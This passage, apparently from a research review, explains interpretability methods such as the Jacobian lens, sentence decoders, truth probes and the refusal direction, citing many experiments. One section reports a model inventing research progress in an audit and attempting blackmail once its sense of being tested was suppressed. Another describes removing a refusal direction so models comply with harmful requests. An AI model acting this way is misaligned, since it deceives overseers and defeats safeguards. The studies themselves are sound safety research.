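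To see how J(l) changes the result, suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the vocabulary has two tokens. The unembedding takes the score of "four" from the first coordinate and the score of "halfway" from the second. The Jacobian for a middle layer has the rows (0, 1) and (2, 0) in one text, and (0, 1) and (0, 0) in another, so their average, J(l), has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). For a new state (3, 1) at this layer, the logit lens gives "four" a score of 3 and "halfway" a score of 1. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the state by J(l), which gives (1, 3), so "four" scores 1 and "halfway" scores 3.

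In this example, the first coordinate promotes "halfway" strongly in one text and not at all in the other. Averaging keeps effects that occur across many texts and weakens those specific to a few. A Jacobian computed for a single input can describe that input much more accurately. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) changed how the derivatives are calculated and obtained Jacobians that reproduce a model's prediction almost exactly, but each only for the input it was computed on. The averaged matrix is less accurate for a single input, but it gives each word the same direction in every text.

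Nanda (2026) explains why a derivative should show intermediate steps better than a trained correction such as the tuned lens. Nanda leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote the review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, at Anthropic's request. The tuned lens learns what usually accompanies a concept by the final layer, including whatever the later layers compute from it. The derivative measures the effect of a very small change in the concept, which is not enough to trigger that extra computation, so it stays closer to what the state already contains.

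Gurnee and colleagues found the same in their comparisons. They collected six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appear in neither the input nor the predicted output, and checked how highly each lens ranked those concepts. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic and poetry. It beat the other two lenses even with matrices from only ten texts. However, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token.

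### Information about later tokens

Because the average includes later positions, the lens ranks words the model may say at some point, not just the next word. Nanda's example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model retrieves facts about him, including basketball and Chicago, before it has read which one it will need. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next token there but is likely to come soon after. This resembles the pre-caching that Wu and colleagues found in small models, where the model computes something at one position because later positions will use it.

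Gurnee and colleagues also tried a version of the lens that measures only the effect on the same position. Nanda points out that this version scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured improvement comes from including effects on later tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues looked at examples, however, they found that it was still better than the logit lens in earlier layers. The future lens, an older method, also targets tokens beyond the next one.

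The most specific evidence about later tokens comes from a rhyming couplet. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight," and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that second line. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the component for "fight" with one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme had also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the model had used the planned ending to choose earlier words.

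### What appears at each depth

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. They place the layers with abstract content at about 38 to 92, using several measures of the lens's output.

| Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a top-ranked token matches the model's next token | almost never | slowly increasing | steeply increasing |
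| Whether a few tokens score far above the rest | hardly at all | strongly | less strongly |
| Whether the same word stays on top at nearby positions | about as often as by chance | much more often | close to chance again |

In arithmetic problems, intermediate results appear in order across the middle layers. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Claude Opus 4.5 must compute 21, then 42, then 49. At the final token position, 21 ranked first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to calculate 3² − 2. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the lists for successive layers showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and then the rest of the word.

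The noise in the early layers may arise because the states there do not contain abstract concepts yet, or because they contain them in a form that the averaged matrix cannot read. To look for a change between layers without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a weighted mixture of the embeddings of two countries. They then measured how close the hidden state at each layer was to the state for either country alone. They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences each. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country's state to the other's as they varied the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country's state and then switched abruptly to the other's.

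So something does change at the depth where the lists become readable, but this doesn't show that earlier states lack usable information. Gurnee and colleagues leave that question open. Sampling layers also makes the boundary look sharper than it is. Middle layers often work well for probes too, but the best layer for a given model and property still has to be found by testing.

### Replacing one concept with another

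A word in the list may be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two words in the hidden state and let the remaining layers run. Each word's direction is its row in the matrix W J(l). If V is a matrix with the two directions as its columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the amounts of the two words in h are c = V⁺h. The new state is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

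where σ swaps the two numbers in c. For example, if the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the state (3, 1, 5) becomes (1, 3, 5). Everything at right angles to the two directions stays as it was.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, similar swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

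In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept ("spider") took effect earlier than swapping the answer ("8"), by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the first swap changed the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" overlapped with the one for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Nanda finds this evidence convincing overall. But in a reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts he looked at, so the separation may be less clear in other models.

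Swaps work much better for some subjects than for others. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, each in several kinds of question. At normal strength, 76 swaps produced the intended answer, and at double strength 101 did. Swaps with countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but none of the 48 swaps with number words worked at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers in a way that bypasses these directions, or its representation of those numbers may not match the tokens.

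This leaves the counting example less certain than the spider example. Gurnee and colleagues use it to show how to interpret the lists, but their evidence that such words affect the output comes from other prompts. "Halfway" could describe the model's progress, or it could be a word that the averaged matrix associates with counting in general. To check, one could have the model count to ten and see whether "halfway" moves from around three to around five. One could also swap "halfway" for "done" and see whether the model stops early.

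### What the lists leave out

The lens has one direction per token, so it has no entry for a concept whose name takes several tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and "blackmail" as "black". The lists also do not show how words relate to each other, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" in a list cannot tell from it what has eight legs.

A hidden state can also be broken down into words in more than one way, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the state has coordinates. With the word directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the state (2, 2) equals both 2(1, 1) and 2(1, 0) + 2(0, 1). Gurnee and colleagues therefore look for combinations of only a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative amounts. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space. This rule can still leave a tie. In the same example, (2, 1) equals both (1, 0) + (1,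 1) and 2(1, 0) + (0, 1), and each combination uses two directions.

They chose 25 because, in the middle layers, adding more word directions typically improved the match no more than adding random ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore refers to a few dozen concepts at a time. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache think this is too many. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues point out that several tokens may describe a single idea. An experiment supports them. After Sonnet 4.5 read a series of unrelated words, about six of them were among its top 25 tokens when all the middle layers were counted together, and only one or two at any single layer.

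When all 80 words in the list were animals, almost all of them ranked highly after the model had read only the first few. A highly ranked word may therefore just belong to the general topic.

Most of a hidden state lies outside the J-space. Combinations of about 25 words accounted for at most 10% of its variance beyond what random directions could explain. But this small part had a large effect on the model's answers. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging states from prompts that imply the concept. About 10–15% of this direction's variance fell within the J-space. Swapping only that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, or in 6% when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

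Other information affects the output without appearing in the lists. Sonnet 4.5 could continue a text with line breaks in the right places, which requires some record of line length, but no numbers appeared in the lists. Numbers did appear when Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the length of a line. Swapping the forties for the sixties then changed its answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not change where it broke lines. In another test, real past-tense sentences strongly activated a difference-in-means probe for tense, but "past" stayed far down the list. A linear probe can therefore detect a property that the Jacobian lens misses.

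### Auditing and tests on open models

These gaps matter when the lens serves as a safety check. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the transcript of an alignment audit in which an auditing agent gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic. The model's reply ignored the results and reported invented research progress. The lens's word lists at the tokens of those results included "fake", "fraud" and "injection". In a scenario designed to tempt Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, words such as "fictional" appeared early on. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model called the situation a test in 3% of replies, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. Nanda is cautious about this result because the intervention also makes certain words less likely in the model's written reasoning, and that alone could change what it does next.

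A forum user commenting on Nanda's review tested whether the lens could detect when Qwen2.5-7B had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on word frequencies in the text. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On controls where the hidden behaviour was absent, the lens scored 0.591. The commenter calls this chance, although the interval of 0.532 to 0.659 lies slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

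The spider example also works in much smaller models than Claude. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page demonstrates it on an open Qwen model. In *J-Space*'s test of Gemma 3 4B, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 with the Jacobian lens and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed "spider". At layer 25, the list shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". This is only one prompt, but it matches the pattern Gurnee and colleagues describe.

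*J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026) comes to the opposite conclusion. Its author, a self-described beginner, compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This mostly agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the Jacobian lens worst at next-token prediction. But at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it also did worse on tokens one to five positions ahead, which is harder to reconcile with their account. The gap there was 8 to 9 nats, and 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability.

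The author averaged the matrices over 30 texts, and later over 150. Leaving the first positions of each text out of the average improved the mean rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408, so the massive activations at first tokens may have distorted the matrices. The logit lens still performed much better. The tests did not look for unspoken intermediate concepts, where the larger models had shown an advantage. It is still unclear how small a model can be before the method stops working.

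### Decoders that write sentences

Other methods describe a hidden state in full sentences, which can express relations and concepts with long names. Patchscopes (2024) inserts the state into a separate prompt and has the model continue the text. LatentQA (2024) trains a language model to answer questions about hidden states, and activation oracles extend this to a broader range of training tasks. The more recent natural language autoencoders use one model to write a description of the state and another to try to reconstruct the state from that description.

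All of these take more compute than the Jacobian lens, and their descriptions may come from the decoder's own guesses rather than the hidden state. A decoder is a language model, so it can write a plausible answer from the question alone. Like any powerful classifier, it may also reconstruct the text from the state and detect a lie or a bug that the original model never detected.

Training a decoder to reconstruct the state offers only partial protection. In natural language autoencoders, both models learn together, so they can come to rely on wording that helps with reconstruction even if what it says is false. Gurnee and colleagues try to limit this with two extensions of their lens. The template lens covers about 12,700 common words, including ones with several tokens. For each word w, Claude writes passages that lead up to the word without using it, and the hidden states at the end of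 these passages give an average μ(w). The direction for the word is

t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

where μ is the overall mean, Σ measures how the coordinates vary together, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is a difference in means that gives less weight to directions in which states vary widely anyway. It found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" where the Jacobian lens had shown only "black" and "phot". It also shares a weakness of the tuned lens, sometimes showing the final answer too early.

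The oracle lens builds on this to produce phrases. One model learns to turn phrases into template directions, and its weights then stay fixed. A second model learns to propose phrases whose directions add up to the hidden state as closely as possible. Fixing the first model's weights prevents the two from jointly giving phrases new meanings during this stage. In Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance in the hidden states after rescaling.

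For a piece of faulty code, one of the decoder's phrases was "TypeError: dictionary changed", while the model's own continuations simply returned the result. The phrase was therefore more than a prediction of the next words. But the prompt included the faulty code, so this example alone can't rule out that the decoder found the bug itself.

A stricter check is to add a known concept to the hidden state when the text does not mention it. In a forum test, Viswanath split concept directions into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it, then added each part separately. When only the outside part was added, the model answered that it noticed nothing, but a natural language autoencoder named the concept almost every time. Viswanath also combined the outside part of one concept with the inside part of another. The model named only the inside concept, while the autoencoder named both.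 Since the text contained neither concept, this is good evidence that the autoencoder was reading the state. However, the test was informal, and an artificially added direction may be easier to read than anything that arises in normal use.

Two simpler controls work with any decoder. Researchers can keep the question the same and replace the hidden state with one from an unrelated prompt. If the description stays the same, it did not come from the state. They can also give a similar language model the original text without the state and see whether it describes the situation equally well. The commenter who tested the lens on Qwen2.5-7B had also trained several sentence decoders for the same task. Each produced a constant output when the model's written reasoning was missing from the input.

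## Finding where a model represents whether a statement is true

In the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", the hidden state at "Chicago" cannot reflect whether the sentence is true, because it depends only on that token and earlier ones. It can contain facts about Chicago, such as the country it is in. "Canada" is the first token at which the model can compare those facts with the claim, and the hidden states at the full stop and later tokens can also contain the result. Experiments have found the recall of the fact and the truth of the whole statement at different tokens.

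### Recalling a fact at the subject

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on unfinished sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". The paper's method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on each sentence.

1. In the clean run, they save every hidden state and note the probability of the correct answer.
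2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of what the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean hidden state, at one layer and token position, and let the model compute the rest as usual.

The drop in probability from the first run to the second is the total effect. The rise from the second run to the third is the indirect effect of the restored state. If the probability of "Seattle" is 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 35% in the restored run, the total effect is 50 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25.

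Across 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject, after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, also had a large effect in the last layers. When Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately at the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

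They also rewrote facts by editing the weights of one middle MLP, and the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the original fact was stored.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the tracing on four models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. It found the same two sites: the last subject token in early to middle layers, where the effect comes mainly from MLPs, and the answer position in upper layers, where it comes mainly from attention. In these models, a token's hidden state can depend on later tokens, so GPT-2's left-to-right order does not explain why recall happens at the subject.

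A detector for false statements has to read the hidden state at or after the token that completes the claim. If a statement places Chicago in Canada, a probe at "Chicago" might show that the model has retrieved "United States", but "Canada" comes three tokens later.

### The last word and the full stop

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for the hidden states that influence a model's judgement of a complete statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They copied one hidden state from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, a method called patching, and measured how far the prediction shifted from FALSE towards TRUE.

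Three groups of states had a large effect: those at the city name, those at the end of the prompt, where the unembedding already turned the states into words like "true", and those at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Those last two tokens are identical in both runs, so their states can differ only because attention has brought in information from the city name.

Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the states in this third group represent whether the statement is true. Patching alone cannot establish this, because replacing Chicago with Toronto changes the city as well as the truth of the sentence. The states might instead represent the claim that Toronto is in Canada, with a later layer computing whether it is true. The patching experiment narrowed down which states to study, and later probes and interventions tested what those states contain.

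The probes used the hidden states at the full stop, at layer 15. At the last word, the states sometimes clustered by word, with all the statements ending in "China" grouped together whether true or false. The full stop is the same token every time, so less of the variation there comes from the token itself. This choice does not work everywhere. The 7B and 13B models gathered information about the statement at the full stop, but the 70B model did so for statements about cities and not for Spanish translations.

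Their results depended little on the exact layer as long as it was in the middle. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found that probes for true and false statements peaked in the middle layers, in every model and dataset it tested. This happens in later layers for harder statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in later layers when each example combined two claims. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared simple factual tasks with arithmetic and tasks that need several steps. On the factual tasks, probes from different layers pointed in different directions in the early layers and became similar after a sharp transition in the middle layers. They converged much less on the other tasks.

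### Choosing a direction

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements that the models could almost certainly classify correctly as true or false, so they used short templates about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and which of two numbers is larger. They also included versions containing "not" and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". For the false statements about cities, they sampled countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true statements, so that a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

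"The Geometry of Truth" compares logistic regression with the difference in means, which it calls a mass-mean probe. The two methods can give different directions when another feature's direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction. Suppose being true adds (1, 0) to a statement's hidden state and being false adds (−1, 0), while an unrelated feature adds either (2, 2) or (−2, −2) to true and false statements alike.

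| Statement | Hidden state | Score on the difference in means (2, 0) | Score on the logistic direction (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| true | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| false | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| false | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

With the threshold at 0, the difference in means misclassifies two of the four states, and the logistic direction classifies them all correctly. The difference in means is better for steering. Adding it, (2, 0), to the false state (1, 2) gives (3, 2), the matching true state. Adding the logistic direction, (1, −1), gives (2, 1), which also scores as true but halves the unrelated feature.

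A covariance correction like the one in the template lens can give the difference in means, v, the same advantage as logistic regression. It changes the score of a hidden state h from vᵀh to vᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. Marks and Tegmark applied the correction only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, because Σ may differ on other datasets.

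On new datasets, the two methods were about equally accurate in the 13B and 70B models, but the difference in means did worse in the 7B model. Probes trained only on number comparisons, both "larger than" and "smaller than", correctly classified over 95% of the Spanish translations in the two larger models. The two sets of statements seem to have little in common apart from being true or false.

### Steering the model's verdict

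To test whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark added them to the states at the end of a Spanish translation and checked whether the model changed its answer between TRUE and FALSE. They scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. The effect is

effect = (D(steered false) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false))

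where D is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. If D is −0.8 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.4 for false ones after steering, the effect is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. At 1, the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones.

| Training texts | 13B, logistic | 13B, difference in means | 70B, logistic | 70B, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
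| cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The difference in means had the larger effect in every row, although both kinds of probe classified these translations about equally well. The gap in effect was much wider in the 13B model. In the reverse test, which made true statements look false, both methods worked well on the 70B model, with effects of 0.89 or more for every direction trained on true and false statements.

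The last row is a problem for the interpretation because its direction came from texts that were not factual statements, yet it changed the verdicts almost as well as most of the others. Those texts ended in either the model's most likely next word or its hundredth most likely. Among the Spanish translations, truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95, so this experiment shows that the directions affect the verdict, but not whether they do so through truth or likelihood. Repeating it on the negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would help separate the two.

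### Answers in the model's own words

A chat model usually writes more than one short claim. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, it may answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city..." and continue for several sentences. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested which token best reveals whether such an answer is correct. They define the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, here "Hartford". They used a language model to find these tokens.

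They trained linear probes on ten datasets and four models, and used a validation set to choose the best layer for each token position. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences that test gender bias (Winobias) and mathematics problems.

| What the detector reads | Mistral 7B: trivia, bias, maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia, bias, maths |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token of the question | 0.76, 0.82, 0.72 | 0.77, 0.80, 0.72 |
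| Hidden state at the last token of the reply | 0.71, 0.82, 0.74 | 0.81, 0.86, 0.82 |
| Hidden state at the last exact answer token | 0.85, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.83, 0.93, 0.95 |
| Lowest output score among the exact answer tokens | 0.75, 0.53, 0.71 | 0.79, 0.61, 0.89 |

The exact answer token was the best choice every time. Compared with the last token of the reply, it raised the AUROC by 0.18 for Mistral on mathematics but by only 0.02 for Llama 3 on trivia. The token right after the answer worked about as well, which fits Marks and Tegmark's results at the full stop. Finding the answer within a reply takes an extra step, which may be difficult when the reply makes several claims. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) instead learns which tokens to use while training the detector.

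The probes also did fairly well on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. At that point, they can only estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. If the model samples two different answers to the same question, that state is identical for both, so the probe cannot tell which is correct.

Orgad and colleagues used a probe at the exact answer to pick one of 30 sampled answers, which improved accuracy on all three tasks. Accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question, such as those where the model gave many different answers and did not give the correct one more often than the others. The hidden states contained information about which answer was correct, but the model's usual way of choosing words made little use of it.

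### How far the probes transfer

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but the probes did little better than a detector that uses only the model's output scores, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They concluded that models have several representations of truthfulness for different skills. Their scores can overstate how well the probes transferred, because a probe that ranked the answers backwards counted as a success.

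The label also differs from Marks and Tegmark's. It records whether the model's own answer is correct, which depends on what the model has learned and how it solves the task. Marks and Tegmark used simple statements that the model only had to recognise as true or false, so a direction that works across many kinds of simple statement could still fail to predict errors in arithmetic.

How well a truth probe works also depends on the format of the text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used truth probes to measure whether models believed false facts that researchers had implanted in them. On multiple-choice questions, the probes rated many of the false answers as true even for the original model, which had never learned the false facts, so the probes may have failed on that format. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) found a strong truth signal in the steps of a model's reasoning, but the signal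 depended on the kind of step, such as making a plan or retrieving a fact, so a single linear probe for all steps worked less well than it could have.

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, tried to improve transfer by using every layer and token. They gave the model a question with a candidate answer and computed the change each layer made to the state at each token, h(l + 1, t) − h(l, t). A small recurrent network (an LSTM) read these changes in order and predicted whether the answer was correct. Subtracting the previous layer's state was meant to remove information about the words themselves and leave what the model is computing.

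A network trained on science questions from ARC-Challenge to read Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states was correct 79.3% of the time on eight other benchmarks, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe at the middle layer. The network's accuracy fell to 70.4% when it read all tokens but only the middle layer, and to 73.7% when it read all layers but only the last token.

The subtraction accounts for less of the gain than using many layers and tokens does. The table compares the same network with and without the subtraction, on benchmarks not used in training.

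| Training data | Linear probe | Network on the states themselves | Network on the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

Only the network trained on OpenBookQA clearly benefited. The network also has 4.76 million weights, compared with a few thousand for a linear probe, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what can be read from the hidden states.

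### What else could separate true from false

A probe might separate true statements from false ones by their likelihood, since a true statement like "Tokyo is in Japan" can also be likely text. With negation, likely text can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark's probes for likely text did worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tended to be false. Their truth probes generally transferred well in the larger models, so those probes must have used more than likelihood.

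Learning to predict text can lead a model to represent whether statements are true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial texts in which true statements appeared with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so the truth of earlier statements helped to predict later ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones. Large models may acquire such a direction differently.

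A probe trained only on positive statements may learn how closely the two things in a sentence are associated rather than whether the sentence is true. It would then accept both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China". In LLaMA-2-13B, the truth directions for city statements and for their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles further up, and aligned only in later layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that at layer 7, a direction that reverses for negated statements explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, while one that works for both kinds explained about 10%. To control for this, researchers can train the probe on both kinds of statement and report accuracy on each separately.

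Pairs of opposites also show how an overall average can mislead. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of the statements alone and compared them with Marks and Tegmark's probes. The wording classifiers were close to useless within most of the datasets. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the wording classifier was right 0% of the time, because the same two numbers in the same order now have the opposite label. The difference-in-means probe was right 7% of the time in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model. *How High Is 0.6?* correctly counts this as better transfer than wording alone, but an accuracy of 7% means that the 13B probe had learned something almost exactly opposite to truth for the new statements.

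Topic can contaminate a direction when the two classes cover different subjects. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tests the same method on a contrast other than true against false, comparing a model's refusals with its invented answers on questions it could not answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, all 147 refusals came from questions about events after the model's training data ended, while the invented answers also covered older events. At the last prompt token, the difference in means picked up topic and how recent the events were. It was 63° from the direction of a logistic probe, which mainly reflected how the model was about to begin its refusal, usually with "As of my knowledge cutoff".

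Marks and Tegmark found the difference in means to be the better direction, and their result differs from this one because the datasets were different. The difference in means cancels an unrelated feature only if the feature has the same average in both classes. In the example with two coordinates, if the feature averaged (1, 1) in true statements and (−1, −1) in false ones, the difference in means would change from (2, 0) to (4, 2). Marks and Tegmark had balanced their statements by topic, whereas Kazei's refusals were inevitably more recent than the invented answers.

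Kazei also tested whether a hidden state helps predict if a model's answer is correct, beyond what can be predicted from the question alone. On his own benchmark, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B beat the best question-only classifier by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. On two public trivia datasets, the advantage was 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen, but 24.9 and 21.3 for Llama 3.2 3B. When Kazei moved the probes between datasets, Llama's kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label, while those for Qwen and Gemma 2 2B lost all of theirs on average. A result from one small model may therefore be a poor guide to another, even at a similar size.

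If the correct reply in training is always the true one, a probe may have learned which reply the model is supposed to give rather than whether a statement is true. Accuracy on that data can't distinguish these two explanations, even if the set is balanced between true and false statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that such a probe can fail when the expected reply differs from the true one, although truth is still linearly readable from the states. It recommends testing on cases where the possible targets disagree, for example where the instructions call for a false answer.

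The other possible explanation is that the hidden states represent whether a statement is widely believed, rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark could not distinguish the two because they used only uncontroversial statements. Doing so would require popular misconceptions that the model can identify as false. A lie detector would also need statements that the model itself represents as false.

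## Harmfulness and refusal at two positions in one prompt

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A direction that separates the two kinds of request could therefore represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both. Researchers first looked for such a direction at the post-instruction tokens, the template markers between the user's text and the model's reply. By then the model has processed the whole request and is about to generate the first word of its reply.

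### Searching for a refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the two sets' mean hidden states at every layer and post-instruction token. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, which gave 160 candidate directions. They chose among these by testing how each affected the model's behaviour.

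Writing out full replies for every candidate would have been slow, so they estimated refusal from the first token of the reply. If P is the total probability of the tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot", then

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

The metric is 0 when P is 50% and about 2.2 when P is 90%. They computed it on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts and selected a direction as follows.

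1. Add the candidate to the hidden states of the harmless prompts. Discard it if the average refusal metric stays at or below 0.
2. Remove the candidate from the hidden states of the harmless prompts. Discard it if the model's next-token probabilities change by a KL divergence (a measure of how far two distributions differ) of 0.1 or more.
3. Discard candidates from the top fifth of the layers. A direction there might simply promote the token "I" rather than represent anything more general.
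4. From the rest, keep the candidate whose removal lowers the refusal metric most on the harmful prompts.

In all 13 models, removing the chosen direction made the model refuse harmful requests less often, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

The search sometimes selected a position other than the last prompt token. The table shows the layer and position selected for some of the models, with layers counted from 0.

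| Model | Token position chosen | Layer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | last prompt token | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen 72B | last prompt token | 62 of 80 |
| Gemma 2B | second-to-last prompt token | 10 of 18 |
| Llama 2 7B | last prompt token | 14 of 32 |
| Llama 2 70B | last prompt token | 21 of 80 |
| Llama 3 8B | fifth-to-last prompt token | 12 of 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | fifth-to-last prompt token | 25 of 80 |

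The selected position was the last prompt token in nine of the 13 models, and the selected layers were between 26% and 78% of the way through the network. In Llama 3, the fifth-to-last token marks the end of the user's turn, so it comes directly after the last instruction token.

Current papers often keep these positions without repeating the search. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B and the fifth-to-last for Llama 3.1 8B. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the last token and sets its layers at 36%, 62.5% and 75% of the model's depth.

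Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect, but acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. They could not tell from their data, because the harmful prompts were also the ones the models refused.

### Four groups of prompts

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by adding requests on which the models made mistakes. They tested the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and sorted requests into four groups.

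| | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | ordinary case, mostly from the collections AdvBench and JailbreakBench | mistake, with many examples from Sorry-Bench |
| Harmless | mistake, from XSTest | ordinary case, from Alpaca and the rest of XSTest |

XSTest contains harmless requests with alarming words, such as one asking how to "strangle options" to make money, which Llama 3 refused. To label refusals, Zhao and colleagues searched the replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". That was reasonable for these models, but *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found such phrases less reliable for a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

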